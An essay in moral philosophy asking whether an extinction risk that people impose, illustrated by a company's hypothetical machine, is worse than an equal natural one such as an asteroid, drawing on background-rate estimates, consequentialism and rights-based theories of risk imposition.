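# The moral difference between natural hazards and risks imposed by people

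## Natural and imposed risk: the terms and the background numbers

The ethics of risk is the branch of moral philosophy concerned with who may expose whom to what danger, and what could justify it. One of its open questions is whether the source of a danger matters. A flood and a leaking chemical plant may threaten the same number of people with the same probability, but people cause the leak. The largest-scale case is human extinction, which could come from an asteroid or a volcano, or from something people build.

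Suppose astronomers find an asteroid with a 1 in 10,000 chance of striking the Earth this century and killing everyone, and a company switches on a machine with a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing everyone over the same hundred years. About eight billion people are alive, so each hazard carries 800,000 expected deaths, which is the probability multiplied by the number of people it would kill. Risk analysts usually mean this product when they say "risk", and by that measure the asteroid and the machine pose equal risks. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), the usage entered the field with a 1975 study of reactor safety, and some analysts now accept no other.

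Any moral difference must therefore come from something the product leaves out. In *Seven Myths of Risk*, the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2000) argued that people take risks, run them or impose them on others, and that it matters whose life is at stake for whose gain. He described many public disputes about risk as a clash between a noun and a verb, with experts measuring "a risk" while the public objects to somebody's risking. The company risked eight billion lives in this second sense, but nobody did so with the asteroid, because nobody put it on its orbit.

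### Four contrasts

Someone who objects to the machine more than to the asteroid could be objecting to any of four things: that people made it, that the rest of the world never agreed to it, that the company is doing something and not just failing to prevent something, or that the company means harm, which it does not in this example. A risk can have some of these features without the others.

| Case | Origin | For the person at risk | Done or allowed | Harm intended |
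|---|---|---|---|---|
| An asteroid nobody can stop | Natural | Involuntary | Neither | No |
| A flood reaches a house whose owner knew the danger | Natural | Voluntary | Neither | No |
| A smoker's lung cancer | Human | Voluntary, as far as addiction leaves a choice | Done, by the smoker | No |
| A neighbour's dam bursts | Human | Involuntary | Done | No |
| A doctor leaves a treatable infection alone | Natural | Involuntary | Allowed | Usually not |
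| An heir watches a child drown for the inheritance | Natural | Involuntary | Allowed | Yes |
| The company's machine | Human | Involuntary | Done | No |

A hazard's origin is the start of the causal chain that leads to harm. A natural hazard is a source of harm that no person set in motion, such as an asteroid or a wild virus. The related legal defense of act of God applies when the harm came from an extraordinary natural event that nobody could have guarded against.

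A voluntary risk is a chance of harm that a person knowingly takes on and could refuse. An imposed risk is a chance of harm that one party's action creates for others who have not agreed to it. Some risks fit neither definition, such as the earthquake risk to a family too poor to move away. The risks of large-scale technology tend to be imposed, which may be why people so readily treat "human-made" and "involuntary" as one idea. Shrader-Frechette (1998), in *Risk*, contrasts societal risks such as gas facilities, which people mostly do not choose, with individual ones such as a fatty diet, which they mostly do. Researchers who want to know how much the difference matters to people often look for a revealed preference, which is one inferred from what people or societies do rather than what they say.

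Intention is a separate matter. The encyclopedia's article on risk compares throwing a brick at someone from a tall building with throwing one off without checking who is below. Both throwers endanger the person below, but no probability calculation obviously captures the moral difference between them. The absence of bad intent also doesn't settle who should pay for the harm. Under strict liability, defendants are liable for harm they cause, however careful they were. Courts apply it to abnormally dangerous (or "ultrahazardous") activities, which stay highly risky even with reasonable care.

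### Doing and allowing

Doing harm means causing it, while allowing harm means failing to prevent it. Someone who pushes a swimmer's head under water does harm, while someone who leaves the life preserver on its hook as he drowns allows it. In both cases the agent could have prevented the death, so if an asteroid kills people and nobody could have stopped it, nobody did or allowed the harm. If a government has the means to deflect the asteroid and declines, it allows the deaths.

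That rough definition will do for most purposes, but philosophers have struggled to make it exact, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* shows. One difficulty is that "causing" can cover inaction. Someone who never waters the houseplants does, in an ordinary sense, cause their deaths. Asking whether the harm would have happened if the agent had never existed, or had stayed at home, doesn't solve the problem. The philosopher Frances Howard-Snyder gives a counterexample in which Franz, an SS officer, tortures a prisoner to death, but if he had been off sick, his colleague Hans would have done the same thing at the same time. The test wrongly implies that Franz merely allowed the death, just because someone else would have killed the prisoner in his absence.

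Philippa Foot looked instead at the agent's relation to the sequence of events that ends in harm. She counted starting the sequence, or keeping it going when it would otherwise have stopped, as doing harm. She counted removing a barrier that would have stopped it, or standing by, as allowing harm. Doing does not require bodily movement, since an actor who fails to turn up spoils the play and does not merely let it be spoiled. Removing a barrier is still the disputed case. Many people feel that a doctor who unplugs one patient from a respirator to save five others allows a death, while an enemy who pulls away the safety net under a falling man kills him. On Foot's scheme, switching on the company's machine clearly starts a sequence.

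The company can't excuse itself by pointing out that the harm is only possible. If a poisoner adds small doses of poison to someone's meals and the victim dies, the poisoner has killed the victim, even if there was a 20% chance that the victim would survive. So a person can do harm through an act that was not certain to cause it. This example doesn't settle how to judge such an act when no harm results, or what chance of harm is too small to object to.

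None of this makes doing harm by definition worse than allowing it. Most people accept killing in self-defence and condemn letting one's own children starve. The main moral theories disagree about whether doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it when everything else is equal. Consequentialists, who hold that acts are right or wrong only because of how good or bad their outcomes are, deny that doing harm is worse in itself. Contractualists hold that an act is wrong if someone affected could reasonably reject the principles that permit it. This lets each person at risk object individually, which adding up expected deaths does not. Those who believe in a right against imposed risk face the problem of paralysis, the objection that a right not to be put at any risk would forbid almost every ordinary act, including driving through town.

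### Natural and moral evil

Philosophers and theologians distinguished natural harms from those caused by people long before anyone calculated an expected death toll. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Concept of Evil* (2013) defines natural evils as bad states of affairs that do not result from the intentions or negligence of moral agents, such as hurricanes and toothaches. Moral evils, such as murder, do result from them. The distinction matters most in discussions of the problem of evil, which asks how suffering can exist if an all-powerful, all-knowing and wholly good God created the world. Human choice might account for murder, but hardly for an earthquake. Pandemics and meteor strikes are usually classed as natural, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kinds and Origins of Evil* describes several attempts to reclassify such things as moral evils, for instance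 by tracing famines and disasters to human damage to the climate. The distinction is only a rough guide to risk. Because negligence counts as moral evil, the deaths from an asteroid that officials could have deflected but carelessly let hit would be a moral evil, even though the hazard was natural. The definition also leaves out whether people consented to a risk.

The Lisbon earthquake of 1755 shows how hard it can be to separate natural from imposed risk. *The Paths of Providence*, by Marques, recounts that some Jesuits proclaimed that God had sent the earthquake to punish the population's sins, while Portugal's chief minister, the later Marquis of Pombal, wanted to see only natural causes. Jean-Jacques Rousseau, in *Rousseau's Letter to Voltaire Regarding the Poem on the Lisbon Earthquake*, written in August 1756, treated the tremor as natural but attributed much of the death toll to people.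 He wrote that nature had not gathered twenty thousand houses of six or seven storeys there. He thought a more scattered city would have lost fewer people, or perhaps none, and that many had died trying to fetch clothes, papers or money.

### The background rate

Extinction is a stricter standard than catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines it biologically, as the point when no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains. An event that killed billions or ended civilisation would not count if anyone survived. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, uses a slightly looser definition, in which virtually everyone dies, across all the environments people inhabit, and the few survivors cannot sustain themselves or reproduce. Extinction risk is the probability that humanity dies out within a stated period. The period matters because a risk of 1 in 10,000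 a year is about a hundred times as high as 1 in 10,000 a century.

The background rate is the yearly probability of human extinction from natural causes alone. Nobody can measure it directly, because humans have never gone extinct. Adding up the known hazards would miss any that nobody has thought of yet. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, avoided both problems by using humanity's long record of survival.

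They assumed a constant extinction rate, which fits the fossil record of many groups of species well. If the yearly rate is μ, the chance that a species lasts at least *t* years is e^(−μt). Anatomically modern humans have been around for at least 200,000 years, going by fossils from Ethiopia. For any proposed rate one can then ask how surprising that survival would be. At 1 in 1,000 a year, the chance of lasting 200,000 years is e^(−200), which is nil for all practical purposes, so the rate cannot have been that high. Lower rates make survival less surprising, and a ceiling comes from deciding how much surprise to tolerate:

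- If survival had to have at least a one in ten chance, μ can be no more than ln(10) / 200,000. That is about 0.000012, or 1 in 87,000 a year.
- If survival could have been as unlikely as one in a million, μ can be no more than ln(1,000,000) / 200,000. That is about 0.000069, or roughly 1 in 14,000 a year.

"An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction" concludes that the yearly probability of extinction from natural causes is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000. Over a century, the chance of extinction is 1 − (1 − p)^100, where p is the yearly chance. For numbers this small, that is very nearly 100p, so the two limits become about 0.7% and 0.1%. Both limits are lower if the human record is counted from an earlier date. A Moroccan fossil extends that record to about 315,000 years, and the genus *Homo* goes back about two million.

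| Record of survival | Probable ceiling, per year | Near-certain ceiling, per year | The same two ceilings, per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 years | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 | 0.1% and 0.7% |
| 315,000 years | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 | 0.07% and 0.4% |
| 2 million years (all of *Homo*) | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 | 0.01% and 0.07% |

These figures are upper bounds, though it is easy to quote them as estimates. At a rate of 1 in a million a year, humanity would have an 82% chance of lasting 200,000 years. At 1 in 100 million, the chance would be 99.8%. The survival record is therefore barely any help in distinguishing between the two rates, although one is a hundred times the other. Saying that the rate is "probably" low also requires a prior assumption about which rates were plausible, because the calculation gives only the chance of surviving this long at a given rate. With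 a one-in-a-million threshold, almost any sensible assumption leads to the same conclusion.

Other evidence fits these ceilings. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues found that the higher estimates for mammals reach 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or about 1 in 560,000 per species each year. The typical species in the human family lasted between 620,000 and 970,000 years, depending on how one corrects for gaps in the fossils. Volcanoes are a possible exception. By one estimate, eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres happen every 17,000 years, much more often than the 1 in 87,000 ceiling. (The paper also puts them above the 1 in 14,000 ceiling, apparently by mistake, since 1 in 17,000 is lower.) But these eruptions are counterexamples only if they tend to kill everyone, and people in South Africa seem to have thrived both before and after the largest eruption of the past two million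 years, 74,000 years ago. The researchers also checked whether the inference is biased because only survivors can do this counting, and judged that this was unlikely to matter much.

It would be a mistake to accept a technology just because its risk is lower than the natural background rate. A risk below the ceiling may still be far above the true background rate. The argument is also an instance of what Hansson calls the sheer size fallacy. *Fallacies of risk* (Curry, 2013) reproduces a passage in which Hansson gives the example of someone who tells the public to accept a technology because it is less dangerous than a falling meteorite. The public isn't choosing between the two, because the risk from meteorites remains either way and accepting the technology adds to it.

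### Why the record says little about new technology

The inference works only for dangers that have stayed the same or shrunk over the period of the record. Asteroids and volcanoes qualify, since humanity has survived 200,000 years of them. Nuclear weapons have existed only since 1945. For those 81 years, the same formula gives a "probable" ceiling of about 1 in 35 a year, a rate at which extinction within a century would be more than 90% likely. The ceiling is that high because the record is short, not because nuclear weapons have been shown to be that dangerous. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, has a record of only a few years, and the models keep changing, so even the assumption of a constant rate fails. Its risk has to be estimated in some other way.

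Some hazards are partly natural and partly human-made, as the Lisbon disaster was. Modern travel can carry a natural disease to places it would never have reached, and a government might mistake a small asteroid impact for a nuclear attack and retaliate. The bound is still somewhat useful for such hazards. If natural disease now had a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of ending humanity, modern conditions would have to have multiplied the old risk by at least 14, or by at least 870 under the strictest ceiling. People would then have created nearly all of the danger, even if the germ itself was natural.

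Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that human-made extinction risks are probably larger than natural ones, though they admit that this part of their case is far more speculative. Their main example is the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war at between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction, the risk that year was more than four times 1 in 14,000, the highest plausible annual risk from natural causes. Kennedy's odds were a guess and the one in a thousand is an assumption, but even if that assumption is four times too high, the risk that year still matched the natural ceiling.

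## The argument that the source of a risk does not matter

If human-made extinction risks are larger than natural ones, they deserve more attention for that reason alone. Many consequentialists would stop there. If an asteroid and a machine are equally likely to kill everyone, they hold, people should worry about the two equally, and it makes no moral difference that somebody built the machine. In steps, the argument is:

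1. How people ought to act depends only on how good or bad the possible outcomes are, each weighted by its probability.
2. Human extinction is the same outcome whatever causes it.
3. So equal probabilities of extinction are equally bad, whatever their source.
4. How much concern a risk deserves depends on how bad it is and on what it would cost to reduce.
5. So two equal probabilities of extinction deserve equal concern, as long as they cost the same to reduce.

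The argument starts from consequentialism applied to uncertain acts. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) stated this as a duty to choose the act with the greatest expected goodness, which is the sum of the value of each possible effect multiplied by its chance. In his example, a rescuer can go west, with a 1 in 4 chance of saving 100 lives and a 3 in 4 chance of saving 20, or go east and be sure of saving 30. Going west saves 25 + 15 = 40 lives on average, so the rescuer ought to go west, regardless of what put the people in danger.

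This approach also lets us judge a dangerous act that causes no harm. Parfit thought that a doctor deserves blame for doing something very likely to kill a patient, even if it happens to save the patient's life. Similarly, a company that switches on a deadly machine for a trivial benefit has acted wrongly even if the machine runs for a century without hurting anyone.

The premise that extinction is always the same outcome is appealing because extinction from any cause prevents all future lives. *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics* (Torres, 2025) retells a case in which Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity and a nuclear war that kills everyone. With today's population, the first war would kill 7.92 billion people, and the second would kill another 80 million. Most people think the step from peace to the first war is worse than the step from the first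 war to the second. Parfit thought the last 80 million deaths made far more difference, because they would rule out all the people who might have lived later. His example involves a war, but an asteroid that killed everyone would cut off the same future.

Other writers on extinction also define their terms without regard to cause. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2013 definition of existential risk. It covers anything that threatens to end Earth-originating intelligent life too early or to permanently wreck its chances of developing well, so asteroids, germs and machines all qualify on the same terms.

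### Cost and size

A 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 8 million expected deaths, whether it comes from an asteroid or a machine. If a government can afford to remove only one of two such risks, a consequentialist would advise it to remove the one that costs less to remove. The prices in this table are invented.

| Option | Chance of extinction removed | Cost | Expected deaths prevented | Cost per expected death prevented |
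|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deflect the asteroid | 1 in 1,000 | $8 billion | 8 million | $1,000 |
| Make the machine safe | 1 in 1,000 | $80 billion | 8 million | $10,000 |
| Make the machine safe by a cheaper method | 1 in 1,000 | $0.8 billion | 8 million | $100 |
| Make a more dangerous machine safe | 1 in 50 | $80 billion | 160 million | $500 |

If addressing the risk from the machine costs $80 billion, the asteroid comes first, because each dollar spent on the asteroid prevents ten times as many expected deaths. The machine comes first if engineers find the cheaper method, or if it is twenty times as dangerous as they thought. Knowing which hazard is natural would not change these rankings.

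The simplest way to remove a risk that people impose is often not to go ahead with the activity, which means giving up whatever benefit it would have brought. A company that endangered everyone to make a slightly better video game would give up very little by stopping. A consequentialist would want it stopped long before anyone spent $8 billion on protection from an asteroid. So consequentialists can share much of the ordinary outrage at reckless companies without giving any weight to where a risk comes from.

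Toby Ord, one of the three researchers who estimated the upper limits on the natural background rate, put natural and human-made risks on a single scale in his book *The Precipice* (2020). His estimates for the following hundred years, discussed in the 80,000 Hours interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, were 1 in a million for an asteroid or comet, 1 in 10,000 for a supervolcano and 1 in a billion for an exploding star. He gave nuclear war and climate change 1 in 1,000 each, engineered pandemics 1 in 30, and unaligned AI, meaning AI whose aims conflict with human ones, 1 in 10. These are one person's judgements from 2020, and they include a permanent collapse of civilisation as well as extinction. Taken at face value, they put the three natural risks together at about 1 in 10,000, and the risk from AI alone at about a thousand times that. Someone who didn't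 care where a risk came from would still put nearly all the effort into human-made risks, unless those also cost a thousand times as much to reduce.

Ord separates natural from human-made risks, but he told 80,000 Hours that he does so because humanity's record of survival limits how large the natural risks can be, but not how large the human-made ones can be. He therefore doesn't count pandemics as natural, even when the germ is wild, because human activity may have made outbreaks more likely and easier to spread. On this approach, "natural" describes hazards whose likelihood past survival helps to estimate, and the label has no moral weight of its own.

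### What a consequentialist can say against human-made risk

A consequentialist can still treat companies and asteroids differently, because people, unlike asteroids, respond to incentives. An engineer may take more care if she could lose her licence for carelessness. Parfit applied consequentialism to blame, arguing that people ought to blame others when doing so makes outcomes better, for instance by changing their motives. That is a reason to condemn a reckless company but not an asteroid. If the risk is extinction, nobody would be left to punish the company afterwards, so any penalty has to be imposed for running the risk, before the harm happens.

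Ord put the total risk for the century at 1 in 6, allowing for the efforts he expected people to make, partly because near misses would alarm them. He put it at about 1 in 3 if humanity carried on mostly ignoring the danger.

Tolerating recklessness also sets a precedent. Failing to deflect one asteroid does not make other impacts more likely, but letting a company get away with a 1 in 1,000 risk of killing everyone may well encourage its rivals to take similar risks. If twenty companies each ran that risk independently, the chance that at least one of them killed everyone would be 1 − (0.999)^20, or about 2%. Parfit made a similar point about nuclear engineers who ignore any chance of one in a million or less. If each of 100 reactors has 1,000 components, and each component has a one in a million chance per day of failing catastrophically, the engineers should expect a catastrophe about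 every ten days.

Technological risk can also grow quickly. Ord told the Los Angeles Review of Books that the risks people pose to themselves exceeded the natural background risk only in the 20th century, with the atomic bomb. If a natural hazard and a machine each began with a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of ending humanity, and the natural hazard's risk stayed constant while the machine's doubled every year, the total risk over ten years would be about 0.1% from the natural hazard and 10% from the machine. A government that waited to see how each developed would therefore accept far more risk from the machine.

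Finally, people feel more fear and distrust when they know who is responsible for a risk. If they learn that a company is risking their lives, they may stop trusting its regulators or other companies. They suffer from this fear and distrust even if no accident ever happens.

These reasons are easy to double-count. If the 1 in 1,000 figure already allows for imitators and rapid growth, a consequentialist can't add a further penalty for them. They are reasons to expect human-made risks to be larger or more urgent, not to care more about a human-made risk of a given size. Fear and distrust are separate harms, but they depend on people finding out about the risk. A company that kept its machine secret would avoid causing them, but that seems a poor reason to think better of the company. A consequentialist would have to answer that secrecy makes accidents more likely, since outsiders can't check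 the machine, and that secrets tend to come out.

### Going extinct and being extinct

Whether extinction is the same outcome every time depends on what is bad about it. Torres separates the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct, using the example of a pandemic that kills everyone. One person might think this is bad only because of the suffering and the 8 billion lives cut short, believing that never existing harms nobody. Another might think the worst part by far is that it would prevent a vast number of future people from living. Torres cites Carl Sagan's estimate that 500 trillion people could live on Earth if humanity lasts another 10 million years. Both people agree that the pandemic gets worse as more people die, but the first thinks the total harm stops rising when the last person dies, while the second thinks it rises sharply at that point.

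For someone who cares only about the process of extinction, the cause can matter a good deal, because some causes involve more suffering than others. Years of hunger after an asteroid impact would be worse than a machine that killed everyone in their sleep, and a slow engineered plague would be worse than an impact that killed everyone instantly. Either a natural or a human cause can therefore be worse. A wild virus and a laboratory virus with identical symptoms would be equally bad, unless being killed by people is worse in itself.

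A consequentialist can think that the source of a risk affects how bad the outcome is. Parfit used "consequentialism" broadly enough to include theories on which deception, coercion and betrayal make an outcome worse in themselves, and someone could add reckless killing to the list. Extinction by machine would then be worse than extinction by asteroid, and the argument for equal concern would fail at its second step, which treats the two outcomes as equally bad.

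The argument fails less badly the more the future counts. Suppose that a death caused by people is a hundred times as bad as the same death from natural causes. If only the deaths matter, extinction by machine is a hundred times as bad as extinction by asteroid. If the loss of Sagan's 500 trillion future people also matters, with each counted as one natural death, extinction by machine is only about 0.16% worse, because the future people lost outnumber the dead by more than 60,000 to one. So people who give great weight to the future can accept the argument almost unchanged, while those who care only about the living have more reason to reject it.

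The state of being extinct could itself depend on the cause in one way. Torres points out that many futurists count whatever succeeds *Homo sapiens* as part of humanity, even if it is non-biological. On that definition, an AI that killed everyone and carried on by itself might not have caused human extinction, while an asteroid could leave nothing behind. The source would then matter, but contrary to what most people expect, the AI would be the lesser evil. Torres classes the more enthusiastic versions of this view as a kind of pro-extinctionism, the position that the human species should die out. If extinction instead means the end of the biological species, the AI and the asteroid would both have caused it.

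All of these positions concern how bad extinction would be, but people also object to extinction on other grounds. *'Humanity'*, a paper on what the word means, suggests in an aside that most people may find extinction obviously bad, "or wrong, depending on its cause". Someone could agree that two extinctions are equally bad and still hold, as many contractualists and defenders of rights would, that only one of them wrongs anybody.

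Parfit called the two positions in this disagreement "agent-neutral" and "agent-relative". Consequentialism is agent-neutral because it gives everyone the same aim, such as reducing deaths. An agent-relative theory gives different people different aims. For example, it may require each person not to kill anyone himself, even if doing so would reduce the total number of killings. Parfit was not yet convinced that consequentialism was the best theory, and he acknowledged that most people accept such agent-relative claims.

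### A forced trade

Agent-neutral and agent-relative theories can give different answers when the only way to lower the total risk is to create a new one. Suppose an asteroid has a 1.1% chance of killing everyone, and the only way to stop it is for a company to switch on a machine that has a 1% chance of killing everyone. The expected death toll is 88 million with the machine off and 80 million with it on. If the source of a risk does not matter, the company would be wrong not to switch the machine on. An agent-relative theory might require it to refuse, because if the machine killed everyone, the company would have killed them.

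The consequentialist answer is less strange than it may sound. The same 8 billion people face either risk, so switching on the machine lowers each person's chance of dying in the catastrophe from 1.1% to 1%, and nobody is put at greater risk for someone else's benefit. A patient makes a similar choice in accepting an operation with a 1% chance of death to cure a disease with a 1.1% chance of death. Unlike the patient, though, the people exposed to the machine's risk have not agreed to it.

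The margin is also very thin. If the machine's true risk is 1.2%, the trade loses 8 million expected lives instead of saving that many, and the people who want to run the machine are poor judges of whether it does. Parfit warned, using killing as his example, that people easily deceive themselves about the effects of something they want to do. He concluded that outcomes would be better if people had a strong disposition not to kill, which gave way only when they believed killing would make things very much better. It isn't obvious whether the trade meets that standard. Eight million expected lives is an enormous number, but it depends on a difference of a tenth of a percentage point between two guesses. A cautious consequentialist could insist on a much wider gap, and on estimates from people with no stake in the machine.

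The world also can't repeat this trade, because the asteroid only needs to be stopped once. If five companies each switched on a machine with a 1% risk and cited the asteroid as justification, the world would replace a risk of 1.1% with one of about 4.9%.

The natural risk in the example also exceeds even the near-certain upper limit on background risk for a whole century, so it could only come from a specific, known threat. On Ord's estimates, ordinary natural risk would take about 11,000 years to add up to 1.1%.

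Suppose a machine would abolish natural extinction risk for the next 11,000 years but carried a 1% chance of killing everyone now. It would still lower the expected number of deaths, at least if the population stays level and each extinction counts only the people alive at the time. But the people alive today faced a natural risk of about 0.01% over the coming century, and the machine would multiply it by a hundred. Almost all of the benefit would go to people born long after them. The claim that AI would make up for its own dangers by removing natural ones has the same problem. Using the machine is no longer in everyone's interest, so the comparison with the patient fails. If the loss of future generations also counts, an early extinction is worse than a late one, and the machine may do more expected harm than good.

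### People as carriers of totals

Critics can object that making living people bear a risk for the sake of a larger sum of well-being treats them as mere means of increasing that sum. Cremer and Kemp say that total utilitarianism, the theory that people should maximise the sum of well-being, views humans as containers that each hold some amount of value. In this view, it does not matter who the containers are or when they live.

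Cremer and Kemp cite a low-end estimate that 10^16 people could live in the future if humanity never leaves Earth. On that estimate, reducing the risk of extinction by one in a million would be worth 10 billion lives, more than the present population. Taken literally, this reasoning implies that it would be better to accept a war that killed 99% of humanity, provided the survivors recovered fully, than an extra one in a million chance of extinction. Torres gives a less extreme example from the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who argued that saving lives in rich countries should take priority over saving lives in poor ones, other things being equal, because people in rich countries are better placed to protect the long-term future.

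Consequentialists can reply that equal concern for asteroids and machines doesn't depend on total utilitarianism. Parfit's definition of consequentialism includes theories that value equality as well as total well-being. Some reasons to fear extinction also don't depend on adding up future lives. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, observes that billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and too early, and that extinction changes whether others outlive them. Some philosophers think this matters because of the number of good lives still to come, but others think humanity is valuable in itself and worth conserving, like other valuable things that already exist. Someone who wants to conserve humanity for its own sake has as much reason to protect it from an asteroid as from a machine.

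They can also deny that adding up expected deaths is disrespectful. The 8 million expected deaths in the original trade represent a small extra chance of dying for every person on Earth. A company that refused to lower that chance because it did not want to cause any deaths itself would be putting its own innocence ahead of everyone's safety.

These replies support the claim that two existing risks of equal size and cost deserve equal concern, but they do much less to show that a company may create a new risk. Cremer and Kemp note that fewer than a quarter of philosophers in one survey identified with consequentialism. They accept that this doesn't make the theory wrong, but argue that with so much disagreement it is dangerous to let a small minority decide for everyone which risks are worth taking. A consequentialist could agree, since a small group relying on one theory and its own estimates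 could be wrong about both. But many people would object even if the group's estimates were correct, because nobody had given it the authority to decide. A count of expected deaths leaves out this objection, since the total is the same whoever makes the choice.

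## Why imposing a risk may wrong people when nature cannot

The objection that nobody gave the company the authority to endanger everyone applies only to those who can have duties. A right is a claim against other people. If a woman has a right not to be killed, everyone else has a duty not to kill her. Asteroids have no duties, so an asteroid that killed all eight billion people on Earth would harm them without violating their rights or wronging them. Officials who could have deflected it might wrong people by failing to do so.

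A company whose machine killed everyone would have wronged them as well as harmed them. But if the risk is 1 in 10,000, the machine will most likely run for the whole century without hurting anyone. Defenders of rights need to explain how the company could wrong people it never harms.

In *Probability, Normalcy and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, Smith gives a case in which imposing a risk seems to wrong someone. One person plays Russian roulette on another who is asleep. The chamber is empty, and the sleeper never learns of it. He has lost nothing, but Smith thinks the shooter has violated his rights. No amount of enjoyment could justify pulling the trigger, a bystander could have used force to prevent it, and the shooter deserves punishment. If the wind instead loosened a roof tile that had the same 1 in 6 chance of killing the sleeper but missed, a bystander could also have caught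 the tile, but nobody would deserve punishment.

### What is wrong with a risk that comes to nothing

The law professor Claire Finkelstein argues that the sleeper did lose something, because being at risk is itself a harm. She distinguishes this "risk-harm" from the "outcome-harm" of being shot, as Steigleder (2012) explains in *Risk and Rights*. The idea has some appeal, because a thief who steals a lottery ticket has taken something from its owner even if the ticket would not have won, and a chance of survival is worth far more. But an asteroid that might hit the Earth also reduces people's chances of survival. If risk is a harm, natural hazards cause it too, and the difference between the asteroid and the machine still has to come from the company's duties.

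Stephen Perry, a philosopher of law, denies that risks are harms. Suppose a quarter of the men exposed to a toxin at work develop a severe lung disease. It does not follow that each of them ran a 25% risk, because perhaps a quarter have a trait that lets the toxin do its damage and the others were never in danger. The 25% would then describe the group, and doctors would apply it to individuals only because they can't tell who has the trait. A machine's design may also already settle whether it will kill everyone, in which case "1 in 10,000" only reflects how much its engineers don't know. Perry still thinks that imposing a risk can violate rights, because people's interest in not being harmed gives them a further interest in others not endangering them, and rights can protect both.

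John Oberdiek argues that imposing a risk on people restricts their autonomy. People need a range of acceptable options to run their own lives, and someone who puts them at risk takes safe options away. If a landowner hides traps along a public path, a walker who misses them all is unhurt, but the safe walk she thought she was choosing was never available to her. A machine that might kill everyone is an extreme case because it leaves no safe option anywhere on Earth.

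Philosophers disagree about how to classify this view. Smith groups it with theories on which risk is a harm, while Steigleder says that Oberdiek rejects those theories. The view also doesn't explain the sleeper's case well, since he had no plans for that minute that the gun could have spoiled. And an asteroid leaves people with as few safe options as the machine does. If autonomy explains the difference, it must be because the company has substituted its own choice for everyone else's.

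Some philosophers influenced by Kant think that risking someone's life is wrong because it fails to respect that person, whatever happens afterwards. *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* (Fried 2015) argues that they still have to show that this respect amounts to more than a limited duty not to harm people. If it doesn't, they have to explain where the limits are, like everyone else.

### Toast and the problem of paralysis

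In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick asked how small a probability of harm can be and still violate the rights of the person who bears it. If any probability is enough, rights forbid nearly everything, which is known as the problem of paralysis. Smith gives the example of making toast, which creates a risk, perhaps one in several billion, of a fire that kills a neighbour. If the fifty residents of a shared building each had a right against all risk, any one of them could forbid the others to make toast.

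A risk threshold is the obvious solution, but it seems to fail because a shooter can get under any threshold by adding guns. Smith considers a threshold of 1 in 500,000, which would permit making toast and forbid ordinary Russian roulette. If the shooter picks at random from 100,000 six-chamber revolvers, only one of which holds a bullet, the sleeper's chance of dying is 1 in 600,000. The threshold would allow this, but it still seems wrong to do it for fun, and a bystander could use force to stop the shooter.

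Thresholds also go wrong when a risk is spread over many people. In an example that Smith takes from the philosopher David McCarthy, a man wants to get rid of a toxic chemical. If he dumps it in a pond, his one neighbour has a 1 in 1,000 chance of harmful exposure. If he dumps it in a river, each of a million people downstream has a 1 in a million chance. Under a threshold between these figures, he may use the river but not the pond. Yet dumping it in the river has about a 63% chance of harming at least one person, if the risks are independent, compared with 0.1% for the pond. Under the same threshold, a company could give everyone on Earth a 1 in a million chance of dying without violating anyone's rights, even though the expected number of deaths would be 8,000.

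McCarthy uses no threshold. He holds that every risk infringes a right, but that good enough reasons can make the infringement permissible. For example, someone who suddenly falls ill and takes a stranger's medicine without asking, because she would otherwise die, infringes the owner's rights but does nothing wrong. But the reasons for making toast are trivial. If they outweigh the neighbour's right, that right must be even more trivial, and critics complain that this gives rights too little weight.

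McCarthy also has to explain why roulette with 100,000 guns is so much worse than making toast, if both infringe a right for a small benefit. His explanation is that the shooter intends to put the sleeper at risk and the toast-maker doesn't. Smith replies with the example of a man whose toaster is broken, and who agrees to play roulette with the 100,000 guns in return for a slice of toast. The man has no wish to endanger anyone, but he acts almost as badly as if he had. Similarly, the company in the extinction example wants only what the machine will bring, not to endanger anyone.

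Steigleder tries to balance people's right not to be exposed to serious risks without sufficient reason against their right, within limits, to do things that put others at risk. A general ban on some activities, presumably including making toast, would take away too much freedom. Other activities would do too much damage to people's well-being if they were generally permitted, so anyone who wants to do them needs a sufficient reason, and this surely applies to building a machine that could kill everyone.

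Smith's own solution is to measure risk by more than probability. Smith calls a death a normal outcome of an act if it needs no special explanation. A death in Russian roulette needs none, because the bullet had to be in some chamber. But if someone dies because a neighbour made toast, people ask what else went wrong, such as faulty wiring or a gas leak. Smith proposes that people have a right against acts that have their death as a normal outcome, or close to one. Russian roulette therefore violates this right however many guns there are, while making toast does not.

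On this account, two machines with the same 1 in 10,000 chance of killing everyone could differ morally. One might draw at random from 10,000 possible results, one of them fatal, while the other might kill people only if several independent safety systems failed at once. Only the random draw would clearly violate the right. But engineers would have to understand a machine very well to know which kind they had built. It is also hard to believe that a 1 in 3 chance of extinction would be acceptable just because it would need an unusual explanation. Smith allows that people may also have a right against high probabilities of harm, but that brings back the problem of where to set the threshold.

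### Paying for risks or sharing them

Another way to avoid paralysis is to let people impose risks as long as they pay compensation. Holm (2016), in *A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, argues that this approach, like thresholds, has serious practical problems. He thinks paralysis seems to defeat a right against risk unless someone can give an adequate account of the threshold.

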